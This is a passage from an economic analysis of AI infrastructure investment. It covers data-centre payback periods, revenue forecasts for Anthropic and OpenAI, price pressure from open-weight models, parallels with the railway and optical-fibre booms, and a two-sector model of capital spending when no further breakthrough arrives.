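The claim is wrong for most owners. SpaceX got its high price because it built first, with its own money, and had capacity ready when Anthropic was short of it. Most owners must sign a customer before anyone will lend them the money to build, so the customer can bargain for a lower rent. Dylan Patel expects most computing to sell for less than $20 billion per gigawatt even at the end of 2027, although he thinks prices will rise if labs try to buy most of the world's supply.

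The $40–50 billion price, which covers servers and networking, also leaves out the building and power supply. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200-megawatt campus, these cost $2.6 billion, or $13 billion per gigawatt. Adding that amount lengthens the payback period at the usual rent to between 3.5 and 6.3 years, though the building will outlast the first chips.

Running costs lengthen the payback period further. Suppose electricity, repairs and staff cost $2 billion a year, and a long contract fixes the rent for the equipment's six-year life. Equipment that costs $45 billion and rents for $12.5 billion a year then returns about 10.5% a year, within the 8% to 15% range that investors might require. With the cheapest equipment and the highest usual rent, the return is about 23%. With the most expensive equipment and the lowest rent, the owner collects $48 billion over six years, less than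 the $50 billion it paid. A small change in rent can therefore determine whether the investment is worthwhile.

The labs' figure of $50 billion per gigawatt also needs correcting, because it applies only to the capacity that serves customers. Anthropic and OpenAI each began 2026 with about two gigawatts and will end it with more than five, so each probably had 3.5 to 4 gigawatts in the third quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion was therefore $17–19 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's was $10–11 billion, or about $15 billion if its revenue is measured the way Anthropic measures its own. At Anthropic's rate, revenue would take two to three years to match the cost of the equipment, even if the lab had no other expenses.

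OpenAI's figure is about the same as the usual rent, which leaves nothing to pay its staff. This helps explain why it loses money while its suppliers do not. A data-centre owner can also earn a decent return on a gigawatt by 2032 even if AI has not transformed the economy, provided the lab renting it can pay the rent every year.

### How past forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of the labs' revenue have mostly been too low.

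| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Amodei, December 2025: Anthropic's revenue will probably pass OpenAI's within a year | It did so in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's projected revenue for the second quarter of 2026: $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic's projected operating profit for that quarter: $559 million | $974 million |
| Anthropic's possible yearly rate by July 2026: $50 billion | More than $65 billion |
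| Dylan Patel, 2026: OpenAI could start making a profit in the third quarter | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion |

The first forecast appeared in a magazine profile that Fortune (2026) quoted when Anthropic began its listing. That forecast is still correct even if OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is adjusted to match Anthropic's accounting. The next three come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the July result comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

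Even a simple extrapolation has predicted Anthropic's revenue well. Early in 2026 Amodei noted that revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous years, and that another such year would take it from $10 billion to $100 billion annualized, though he guessed that growth would slow somewhat. If revenue rises by 47% in the fourth quarter, as it did in the third, it will reach $25 billion for the quarter, or $100 billion annualized.

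OpenAI's revenue grew strongly, but the forecast that it would make a profit was wrong. Revenue is easier to predict than profit when a lab can choose to spend whatever it takes in. Comparisons can also go wrong when labs state their sales as a yearly rate, meaning a short period's sales multiplied by the number of such periods in a year. This rate exceeds actual annual revenue whenever sales are rising. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about half the yearly rate it had reached by July.

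This record covers about a year of an extraordinary boom, and most of it concerns one company that did better than its rivals. It is good reason to doubt that AI demand is about to collapse, but investors can infer little from it about 2030, let alone 2036. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it does not expect comparable growth to continue. Amodei, however, expects AI revenue in the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and finds it hard to imagine less than trillions by 2030, because he expects AI to match a "country of geniuses" by then. If transformative AI arrives only after 2036, his reason for expecting the jump to trillions by 2030 no longer holds.

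### The growth that the equipment requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to paying for their share of the equipment than the totals suggest. Dylan Patel estimates that about a third of the AI computing coming online in 2026 is for them. A third of the revenue required in 2027 would be $160–260 billion, and the two labs already have sales of $125 billion a year. The equipment's owners must earn the other $320–520 billion from other customers or from their own products, where there is much less evidence of revenue.

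How fast total revenue has to grow depends on what companies build during the delay. On the steady-growth path, capex would rise by 16% a year, as in the Goldman Sachs projection. On the slow-adoption path, companies would hold it at $755 billion a year while they wait for customers. On the plateau path, they would invest $1.1 trillion a year in 2027 and 2028, mostly under existing plans, and then stop. The table uses the same returns and depreciation rates as before, and a 60% margin. Its growth rates start from the labs' $125 billion, and those in brackets start from $250 billion.

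| Path | Revenue needed in 2030, $ billions | Yearly growth to 2030 | Revenue needed in 2036, $ billions | Yearly growth to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1,320–1,950 | 80–99% (52–67%) | 3,950–5,330 | 41–46% (32–36%) |
| Slow adoption | 1,040–1,490 | 70–86% (43–56%) | 1,600–1,920 | 29–31% (20–23%) |
| Plateau | 960–1,290 | 66–79% (40–51%) | 230–360 | 6–11% (0–4%) |

These requirements include equipment for ordinary cloud computing and other non-AI work. Excluding that equipment would lower the requirements by about a fifth, which would reduce the growth rates to 2030 by roughly ten percentage points and those to 2036 by roughly three.

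All the rates to 2030 are far below the labs' recent growth. Their combined revenue rose more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But a company's growth usually slows as it gets larger, and the result depends on how quickly. If revenue triples in the first year, doubles in the second, and then grows by 50% and 30%, it will reach almost $1.5 trillion in 2030. That is enough on the slow-adoption and plateau paths, and within the range for steady growth. If it doubles in the first year and then grows by 50%, 30% and 20%, it will reach less than $600 billion, which is too little on all three paths. If revenue started at $250 billion, the slower sequence would bring it to about $1.2 trillion, so the result depends heavily on the size of the unreported gains.

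On the slow-adoption path, the required revenue is hard to reach mostly in the first few years. After 2030 revenue has to grow by only about 4–7% a year. But the path assumes that customers take a long time to reorganise their work, so revenue is likely to be weakest in the early years, when the required amount rises fastest. A company with other profits can wait for customers to reorganise, but it will earn a lower return.

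The steady-growth path would require $4.0–5.3 trillion in revenue in 2036. That equals 8–11% of the world's current wages, which Dwarkesh Patel puts at about $50 trillion a year. If customers were paying that much for AI, it would be hard to say that AI had not yet transformed the economy. If transformative AI did take ten years, revenue would probably be lower, and companies would then have to let their capex grow by much less than 16% a year.

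On the plateau path, revenue has to arrive before progress stops, because customers would have little reason to increase their spending afterward. The equipment would have to bring in $1.1–1.7 trillion from customers in 2029, 9 to 14 times the labs' current sales. The requirement then falls quickly as the equipment ages, to 2 to 3 times current sales by 2036. Owners still in business by then could cover it easily, but they would have taken most of their losses in the first few years after the stall.

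## Who keeps the revenue as competition grows

All these growth rates are based on the assumption that AI companies can keep a healthy margin on what they sell. But if several companies can do a task equally well, each can win customers by undercutting the others, and the price falls towards the cost of doing the task. Most of the benefit then goes to customers. Ten years is a long time for rivals to catch up, so investors could lose money even if they are right about the value of AI.

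### The capture share

The capture share is the part of AI's value that its sellers keep as revenue. Suppose an AI system does bookkeeping that used to cost a firm $100,000 a year in wages, and the firm pays $20,000 a year for it. The capture share is 20%, and the firm keeps the other $80,000.

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they created. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated their profits for major industries and for American nonfarm business, and put their overall share at 2.2% of the total benefit to society. The share is low partly because rivals copy. An innovator keeps about 7% at first, but imitation shrinks that share by about 20% a year, which would leave 2.3% after five years and 0.8% after ten.

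The 2.2% measures extra profit, which is much smaller than revenue. If the bookkeeping system costs $18,000 a year to provide, including equipment, the seller makes a profit of $2,000. That is only 2.4% of the $82,000 that society saves, but the seller has still covered the cost of the equipment. A low share on Nordhaus's measure therefore mainly hurts shareholders who paid a price that assumed extraordinary profits. The equipment's owners lose money when prices fall below the full cost. This can easily happen because owners will rent out a chip they already have at any price above its running cost.

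Nordhaus's figure also averages half a century of innovations, many of them much easier to copy than a frontier AI model. A 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations by the economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues is more encouraging for sellers. The median return was 25% a year for the innovation's owner and 56% for society as a whole.

### How much customers would have to save

On the stricter of the user-cost estimates, the hyperscalers' equipment must earn about $667 billion a year above running costs. A calculation from July 2026 converts this into savings on wages. It counts the tasks that are within current AI's abilities, need little physical work and face no regulatory barrier. These account for about 59% of American wages, or $8.46 trillion a year. If sellers keep a third of what customers save, customers have to save

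$667 billion / (1/3) = $2.0 trillion a year

or about 24% of those wages.

This result treats everything the sellers keep as gross profit. If running costs take 40% of revenue, the sellers need $1.1 trillion of revenue, and customers have to save $3.3 trillion. In general, the required saving as a share of wages is

R / (m × c × W)

where R is the required gross profit, m the margin, c the capture share and W the wages for work that AI could help with.

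The table's last column extends the calculation to the whole world, using Dwarkesh Patel's figure of $50 trillion for total wages and again assuming that AI could help with 59% of the work. This estimate is generous, because more of the work in poorer countries is physical, and replacing a low-paid worker saves less.

| Capture share | US wages, no running costs | US wages, 60% margin | Worldwide wages, 60% margin |
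|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 19% | 5% |
| One third | 24% | 39% | 11% |
| 20% | 39% | 66% | 19% |
| 10% | 79% | 131% | 38% |
| 2.2% | 358% | 597% | 171% |

If sellers collected 10% of the wages AI saved and kept a 60% margin, sales to American customers would not cover the cost of the equipment even if AI did all of this work. The sellers would also need customers abroad, or products whose value doesn't come from saving wages, such as better advertising and new medicines.

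If transformative AI is ten years away, a low share of the savings from AI is especially a problem for the companies selling it. If they keep a third, the savings needed to cover their investment are about 11% of US GDP, which would add roughly 1% a year to output over a decade. That would be a large gain, but far short of an industrial revolution. If they keep 10%, the savings have to reach 35% of GDP, or about 3% a year. The companies would then need something close to transformative AI to pay for equipment they bought long before it arrived.

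### Cheap models limit what labs can charge

Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, are the most direct threat to the capture share. Any data centre can offer these models, so competition keeps their price close to the cost of computing.

Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones faster than they used to. According to SemiAnalysis, they took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI. They matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 they were about four months behind the best closed models on average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It rates both kinds of model as good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

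Estimates of the price gap between closed and open models differ much more. Mozilla compared leading models in September 2026. Tunguz (2026) compared open models with GPT-5.2, which was seven months old by then. Liao cites average prices from the OpenRouter marketplace, where closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens (words or parts of words) and open models cost $0.23.

| Comparison | How much cheaper the open model is |
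|---|---|
| Best open model and the leading closed model (Mozilla) | 40% |
| Open model scoring two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 (Mozilla) | 70% |
| Median open frontier model and GPT-5.2 (Tunguz) | 15% |
| Cheapest open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and GPT-5.2 (Tunguz) | 90% |
| Average open and average closed model on OpenRouter (Liao) | 88% |

The larger price gaps partly reflect quality, since the cheapest models are often less capable. For a customer who wants a model nearly as good as the best, the discount is about 40% to 70%.

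A customer's alternatives limit what a lab can charge. Suppose a task saves $100 in wages when a model completes it. An open model costs 25 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed model succeeds 90% of the time. The most the customer will pay for the closed model is

$0.25 + (0.90 – 0.80) × $100 = $10.25

which is about 11% of the $90 that the closed model saves on average. If the open model improves to 89%, the limit drops to $1.25, or 1.4% of the saving. The closed model is as useful as before, but the lab has lost most of its revenue. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, makes the same point about the market as a whole: open-weight models can set the price without winning much market share.

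Some large customers are already switching to open models. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on them and plans to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so at OpenRouter's average prices the change would cut its yearly bill from about $20 million to $12 million and halve its spending on closed models. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It has started sending some users' requests to open models. Its technology chief thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90% of its tasks, so Tinder would gain little from a better one.

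Rivals can also copy a leading model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. They still need chips and skilled staff, but they get some of the benefit of the leader's research for the price of its output. A lab can ban this in its terms of use, but it can't easily tell a copier from an ordinary heavy user.

Even without copying, the price of a given capability falls quickly. Dubach reports that processing a million tokens with a model like GPT-3 cost about $20 in 2020 and 7 cents by early 2026, a 280-fold drop, or roughly threefold a year. He also cites Epoch AI's median estimate of a 50-fold drop per year, but that rate can only hold for short periods, since five years of it would lower the price more than 300-million-fold. Threefold a year is therefore the safer assumption for a decade. A lab whose price falls threefold must sell three times as much to earn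 the same revenue.

### Why customers still pay for the leading models

So far, lower prices have come with much higher sales. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) describes a price war that may hurt margins but is increasing demand, and Anthropic's third quarter fits that description. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference said open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping companies control their costs while getting as much or more out of AI. Under these conditions, sellers' revenue can keep growing even as they capture a smaller share of the value AI creates.

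Customers have also been willing to pay for quality. In the OpenRouter data that Liao relays, closed models handled most of the tokens and took almost all the revenue, although they cost eight times as much as open models. This price gap makes revenue shares exaggerate closed models' lead in usage. At those prices, open models handling a quarter of the tokens would take only 4% of the revenue. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open models were still far from the norm in large companies, although several executives were experimenting with them.

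Labs can charge a premium for the best model only while progress continues. On the steady-growth path, they can keep offering abilities that open models lack, such as finishing longer projects. Open models would catch up within a few more months on the plateau path, and the premium would disappear. The labs' savings on research would then go largely to customers as lower prices.

Another reason to expect decent margins is that very few companies can train a frontier model. The four highest-ranked models in Mozilla's September comparison were all closed. A small group of sellers can avoid a price war if each expects the others to match any cut. But this restraint fails if one company doesn't need to make money from its model. In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a large model that it calls the most capable American open-weight one. Meta makes its money from advertising,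 so it can afford to give away what its competitors sell.

Meta's position also shows the value of a way to reach customers. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or business sales force through which to sell its closed frontier model, Muse Wonder. Google and Microsoft can build AI into the email, document and cloud services that companies already use. A company that relies on these products to manage its files, permissions and records cannot replace them quickly. Integrated products are probably the best protection against competition if adoption is slow, because customers would spend years reorganising their work around them.

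A shortage of computing power protects the revenue of chip owners more than that of the labs. Open models need chips too, so a hyperscaler can rent capacity to whoever runs them. If all the chips are in use, rents stay high and even an open model is expensive to run. The protection weakens when chip production catches up with demand, or when models need less computing power. Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, so some of its users may not need a data centre.

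### Railways in the 1840s

British investors in the 1840s were right that railways would transform the country, but most of them did badly. Their spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). The five hyperscalers' spending in 2026 is about 2.5% of American GDP. Railway investment from 1845 through 1850 totaled about 28% of one year's GDP, compared with about 8% for the hyperscalers from 2024 through 2027.

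Demand for the railways did grow, but the network grew faster.

| Year | Miles in service | Revenue, £ millions | Revenue per mile, £ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1856 | 8,707 | 22.0 | 2,527 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Total railway revenue doubled in five years and more than quadrupled in 15, but revenue per mile took 11 years to return to its 1845 level. Share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that rose from £50 to £120, then fell to £20 by the end of 1849.

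Odlyzko traces the losses to several forecasting errors. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took 50% of revenue rather than the 40% investors had expected, and revenue was 30–40% lower than forecast. A line that was supposed to cost £100 and earn £7 a year would instead have cost £150 and earned £3.50 to £4.10. Its return of 2.3–2.7% would have been less than the 3% available on government bonds.

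Competition contributed to the low revenue. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) used a timetable guide to work out which journeys passengers could make by another line. Established railway companies had a complete monopoly on 72% of their routes in 1843 but only 32% in 1850, partly because they had built lines to keep rivals out. Passenger numbers rose by 180% during the 1840s but passenger revenue rose by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. Dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% in 1850 and stayed well below their old level for the next 20 years.

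Some railway investors did well at the expense of ordinary shareholders. Railway companies had borrowed at high interest rates and had bought or leased other lines on generous terms, and they nearly always paid what they owed to the lenders and the owners of those lines.

The public gained much more from British railways than shareholders did. *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) cites an estimate that railways returned 15–20% a year to society between 1830 and 1870, counting users' benefits as well as profits. The paper's own figures for 15 major companies show a return on capital of only about 4–5% from the 1870s onwards. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that the owners kept roughly a fifth to a third of the return, well above Nordhaus's 2.2%.

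The British railway boom of the 1830s ended differently. Investors put in money on a scale comparable, relative to GDP, to about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) finds that the investment was wildly speculative but still profitable. Share prices fell at first, but the lines succeeded once they opened. This success helped persuade investors to spend far more in the 1840s, when the busiest districts already had railways. An early profit on AI equipment would therefore be weak evidence that a much larger round of spending will be profitable.

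### Optical fibre in the 1990s

Telecommunications companies made a similar mistake with optical fibre, the glass threads that carry internet traffic. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* compares supply and demand on American long-distance networks between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies increased the total length of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much traffic. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

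Many companies had believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was really doubling about once a year. They also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, although the internet used only 10% of its capacity in 1997. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Four years of growth at those rates gives

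0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

times the original demand. If internet traffic had doubled every three months, it would have grown more than 65,000-fold.

Lightwave's *The most important story of the last 30 years* describes eight telecom carriers whose plans each required 60% of the market on the same five routes, so the plans could not all succeed. Prices collapsed when the carriers had to compete for the traffic that existed. According to Deseret News, a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by June 2001.

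Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* gives an estimate that traffic filled only 5–15% of the internet backbone capacity that companies had fully equipped. This is a better measure of waste than the claim, common in reports at the time, that 95% of the fibre was unused. That figure overstates the waste because a company already digging a trench can cheaply lay extra fibre for later.

Spending on telecommunications equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Optics & Photonics News' *OSA Centennial Snapshots* puts the losses from the fibre bubble in the trillion-dollar range. The winners included internet users and the companies that bought networks after their builders failed. The carrier Winstar's networks sold in bankruptcy court for "pennies on the dollar",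 according to NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean*. Dubach says the infrastructure took about a decade to fill, though some of the fibre was never used. Communications of the ACM describes companies laying new cable while miles of 1990s fibre still carried no data.

Overbuilding does not require foolish investors. Li (2026), in *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, models a technology that will multiply productivity by an unknown factor A. Companies can discover A only by installing more equipment and seeing whether it pays off. Each success tells them that A is larger than the level they have already reached. Investment accelerates until it reaches or passes the right amount if

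H(γA) / H(A) < 1/γ for every γ > 1

where H(A) is roughly the chance that the technology's limit is at A, given that it is no lower. When A doubles, for example, this chance must fall by more than half. Success then makes investors so much more optimistic that they can build too much just before they find the limit. In one numerical example, the boom lasts nine years before it overshoots.

Li's model describes how steady growth could plateau after years of good results. In early 2026, American investment in equipment and intellectual property was only slightly below its 2000 peak of 11.5% of GDP.

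### Busy chips and dark fibre

Customers use nearly all of today's AI chips as soon as they are running, whereas companies laid most of the fibre before anyone needed it. Chips also lose most of their value in about five years, while fibre can last for decades.

Full use is good evidence that the demand is real, although investors' money pays for some of it. But full use now doesn't rule out a glut later. The fibre glut came more from the 100-fold improvement in what each fibre could carry than from the fivefold increase in the total length of fibre, and the falling cost per task in AI is a close parallel. If companies double their stock of chips in a year and better software lets each chip do three times as many tasks, capacity rises sixfold. Demand has kept up with increases like this so far, as Tinder's bill shows. On the slow-adoption path it might not, because customers would take years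 to find enough work for the models.

The short life of chips makes a long wait more expensive. An investor who bought fibre cheaply in 2002 could still use it when traffic caught up years later, and railway companies were still using many Victorian tunnels and embankments after 1950. But even an investor who bought AI chips at a bankruptcy sale would have to earn the money back within a few years. An AI site's buildings and grid connections are the closest equivalent to the railway tunnels, but they are the smaller part of its cost.

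Short chip lives should also help clear a glut. By the end of 2001, fibre capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand. Even if total demand had doubled every year after that, it would have taken seven years to catch up. Owners of AI chips would normally replace them much sooner than that, and could buy fewer replacements. On the plateau path, however, few better chips would be available, so the old ones could stay in use for years and keep rents low.

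## What an economic model implies if no further breakthrough comes

Companies that can stop replacing their chips will cut spending once they no longer expect AI to improve much. Wachter and Wachter's June 2026 model gives an idea of how deep the cut could be. It also separates equipment that income from existing AI could pay for from equipment that makes sense only if another breakthrough is likely soon.

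### Two sectors and rare jumps

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector, made up of the five hyperscalers, and everything else. Each sector's yearly output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where K is the value of its equipment and z is its productivity. More equipment raises output, but each extra dollar of it earns less than the one before. In most years, productivity in the AI sector stays the same. Occasionally, with probability p each year, a breakthrough multiplies it by a factor J.

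Companies buy equipment until they expect the next dollar's worth to earn only its user cost. With a required return r of 15% and depreciation δ of 25%, that is 40 cents a year. They must choose next year's equipment before they know whether a jump will come. The stock they want is

K = z × [Ω / (3(r + δ))]^1.5, where Ω = 1 – p + p × J^(2/3)

Ω equals 1 if a jump is impossible and rises as a jump becomes more likely. The desired stock of equipment is proportional to productivity, z, so if a company's productivity doubles, it wants twice as much equipment.

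### Why the spending implies a 2.7-fold gain

In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that just replaced the 25% of their equipment's value that they lost each year, the equipment was worth $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter treat the spending from 2024 through 2027 as a response to a jump that had already happened. With their simplified timing, in which the whole expansion comes in the first year and only replacement in the next three,

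total spending = 620 × [δ + (J – 1) + 3δJ]

Setting the total to $2,452 billion and solving for J gives

J = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The stock of equipment also grows 2.7-fold, to $1,669 billion, and each dollar of it still earns 40 cents a year. If productivity had not risen, each dollar of this larger stock would earn only 21 cents a year, less than the 25 cents it loses in value, for a return of about –4% a year.

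This is fairly encouraging for long timelines, because the purchases through 2027 depend on a large gain in earnings but not on transformative AI. The equipment must earn $667 billion a year above running costs, compared with $248 billion before the jump. At a 60% margin, the leading labs' sales of $125 billion a year would cover about 18% of the increase, and twice those sales would cover 36%. The companies still have until the end of 2027 to install the rest of the equipment.

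Jessica Wachter said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026) that the 2.7-fold gain should arrive by 2030 but might take until 2034. A four-year delay would be expensive because equipment in use in 2030 would have lost about two thirds of its value by 2034.

### Only next year's chance matters

The table shows how the desired stock depends on the chance of another 2.7-fold jump. Wachter and Wachter give the stocks for 0%, 4% and 50%, and the other figures follow from their formula.

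| Chance of a jump next year | Desired equipment, $ billions | Increase | Return next year if no jump comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,669 | – | 15.0% |
| 4% | 1,763 | 6% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 1,908 | 14% | 11.6% |
| 25% | 2,287 | 37% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 2,966 | 78% | 2.3% |

In this version of the model, companies can buy or sell any amount of equipment every year, so the chance of a breakthrough in later years does not affect how much they should buy now. A company that expects a breakthrough in 2037 can wait until 2036 to buy equipment for it. If it is certain that no breakthrough will come before 2037, it should buy the same amount in 2026 as a company that expects no breakthrough at all.

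The 4% figure comes from share prices. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies paid dividends of about 1.06% of their share price. Investors who require 8% a year must therefore expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of this growth to jumps in the AI sector, each of which adds 169% to productivity, so the yearly chance of a jump is 0.07/1.69, or about 4%.

That estimate is rough because dividends also grow for ordinary reasons. The paper uses a growth rate of 2.5% for normal times. If that much of the dividend growth came from the rest of the economy, the chance would be only 2.7% a year. Even at 4%, the wait in the model is usually more than ten years once the next few years have passed.

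### When building takes years

Real companies have to order equipment before they need it. If delivery takes L years and the company cannot change its order, Ω in the formula becomes Ω^L. At a 4% yearly chance of a breakthrough, the desired stock rises by 6% with a one-year lead time, 18% with a three-year lead time, and 47% with a seven-year lead time.

Lead times still don't justify buying chips in 2026 for a breakthrough that cannot come before 2037. With a three-year lead time, the company would order them in 2034. If a grid connection takes seven years, it would apply for one in 2030.

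Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that expectations about later years matter when companies cannot adjust instantly, but they do not calculate how much. The standard theory of adjustment costs predicts that investment is highest just after a jump and then slows, whereas actual spending has accelerated. They instead use a simple rule in which companies close one third of the gap between actual and desired equipment each year from 2029. The desired amount still depends only on the chance of a breakthrough in the next year, so the paper offers little guidance on how much to build early for a distant payoff.

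### The path without another jump

Wachter and Wachter assume that for two years from 2028, companies see a 50% chance of a jump in the following year, and that the chance then falls to 4%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because they had evidence for it. The two 50% chances give three scenarios. The table's capital income column comes from their May 2026 slides.

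| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Equipment afterwards, $ billions | Yearly spending to maintain it, $ billions | Yearly income from it, $ billions | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 1,763 | 441 | 680 | 5% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 4,745 | 1,186 | 1,830 | 20% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 12,769 | 3,192 | 4,930 | 58% |

The paper's "transformative" scenario adds 20% to output, well short of an industrial revolution, so it is milder than transformative AI. Combining the 50% chances with the later 4% chance gives a probability of about one in five that no further jump comes through 2036.

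In that case, spending would rise sharply before it fell. The next table compares the model's path with the analysts' consensus that Vanguard compiled. The third column applies the one-third rule to the drop after 2029.

| Year | No further jump, instant adjustment, $ billions | No further jump, gradual adjustment, $ billions | Analysts' consensus, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,090 | 1,090 | about 1,100 |
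| 2028 | 1,715 | 1,715 | about 1,200 |
| 2029 | 741 | 741 | about 1,100 |
| 2030 | –462 | 340 | about 1,200 |
| 2031 | 441 | 374 | – |

In 2028 companies buy $1.7 trillion of equipment to be ready for a possible jump. When no jump comes in 2029, they only replace what has worn out, because one might still come in 2030. When none comes in 2030 either, they own far more equipment than they want. The negative figure means they would sell some of it. The whole industry could hardly do that at once, so the gradual path is more realistic.

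In both 2029 and 2030, the companies would earn about 2.3% rather than 15% on nearly $3 trillion of equipment, a shortfall of about $380 billion a year. The shortfall comes from equipment they bought for a breakthrough that did not arrive. AI would still be 2.7 times as productive as before the boom.

Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that there would be "a massive slowdown in investment" if everyone came to believe no more jumps were coming. Chip makers would suffer first, because their sales depend on how much data-centre owners buy each year rather than on how much they already own.

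This scenario is closest to the plateau path. Wachter and Wachter leave out ordinary growth between jumps. On the steady-growth path, that growth would soften the fall. If AI productivity grew by 10% a year, for example, companies would need to spend 35% of their equipment's value each year, initially about $620 billion instead of $441 billion.

### What level spending assumes

Analysts' forecasts of flat spending are optimistic by the model's standard, though they look cautious next to recent growth. Spending $1.1–1.2 trillion a year would eventually maintain $4.4–4.8 trillion of equipment. That is about what companies would want after one more 2.7-fold jump, and more than twice what they would want without that jump. Wachter and Wachter had themselves called flat spending of $1.1 trillion the moderate case in their May slides.

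The flat line may not be a considered forecast for the late 2020s. According to *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026), analysts raised their capex estimates for the 2027 financial year by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. Dell'Oro Group (2026), a market research firm, nearly doubled its forecast for worldwide data-centre capex in 2030 between January and August, to more than $3 trillion. Analysts who revise their forecasts this much may be extending the last known figure until the companies give them a new one. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar consensus of $5.3 trillion of further spending by 2030, so the two totals are not independent evidence.

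### How far to trust the 2.7

The calculation assumes that the investment will break even, so it cannot show that it will pay off. The 2.7 is the gain needed to make the spending worthwhile. When a listener pointed this out, Jessica Wachter agreed but defended the assumption, saying that the largest companies have mostly allocated their capital well over the past 20 years.

Managers could be too optimistic, as they were about optical fibre, so the May slides describe 2.7 as an upper limit on the true gain. In a model by Caballero, an economist at MIT, a boom can leave useful equipment behind even though investors overpaid. If companies install enough equipment before investors learn that prices were too high, the economy keeps the larger stock and workers earn higher wages, while the owners of capital bear the losses. If investors learn too soon, the transition to that larger stock fails.

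Rivalry could also explain some of the spending. Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company and find that Amazon needs a 2.0-fold gain, Meta 2.5, Alphabet 3.1, Microsoft 3.6 and Oracle 6.1. Any one of these gains could be possible for a company that won its market, but the five companies could not all achieve them if they are counting on the same customers. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) also links investment to rivalry, using a model in which the returns to a smarter AI rise so steeply that companies invest as much as they can, partly to stay ahead.

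The 15% required return does not affect the 2.7 figure, because it affects the desired stock equally before and after the jump. If the required return had fallen from 15% to 10% during the boom, that alone would have raised the desired stock by 22%, so the spending would imply a smaller gain in productivity. The timing of purchases and the depreciation rate also affect the result. The last column assumes no chance of another jump.

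| Version of the calculation | Productivity gain needed | Yearly spending to maintain the equipment, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 | 417 |
| Most purchases come late in the period, as they did | 3.4–5.0 | 530–775 |
| Depreciation of 15% instead of 25% | 2.2 | 344 |
| Required return fell from 15% to 10% | 2.2 | 417 |

The size of the gain is therefore quite uncertain, but in every version of the model, companies that expected no further jump would spend at least 29% less than the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. In most versions, they would spend more than 50% less.

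The paper's conversion of dollars into electricity is a less important problem. Wachter and Wachter assume that a gigawatt of computing costs $12.5 billion to build, based on Dario Amodei's remark on the Dwarkesh Podcast that one costs "on the order of $10-15 billion a year". Amodei seems to have meant a yearly cost, and his figure matches the usual yearly rent for a gigawatt. At the $41 billion per gigawatt implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's example, the equipment in the scenario without another jump would draw about 43 gigawatts rather than 141. The conversion affects comparisons with forecasts in gigawatts, but not the 2.7 or the GDP figures.

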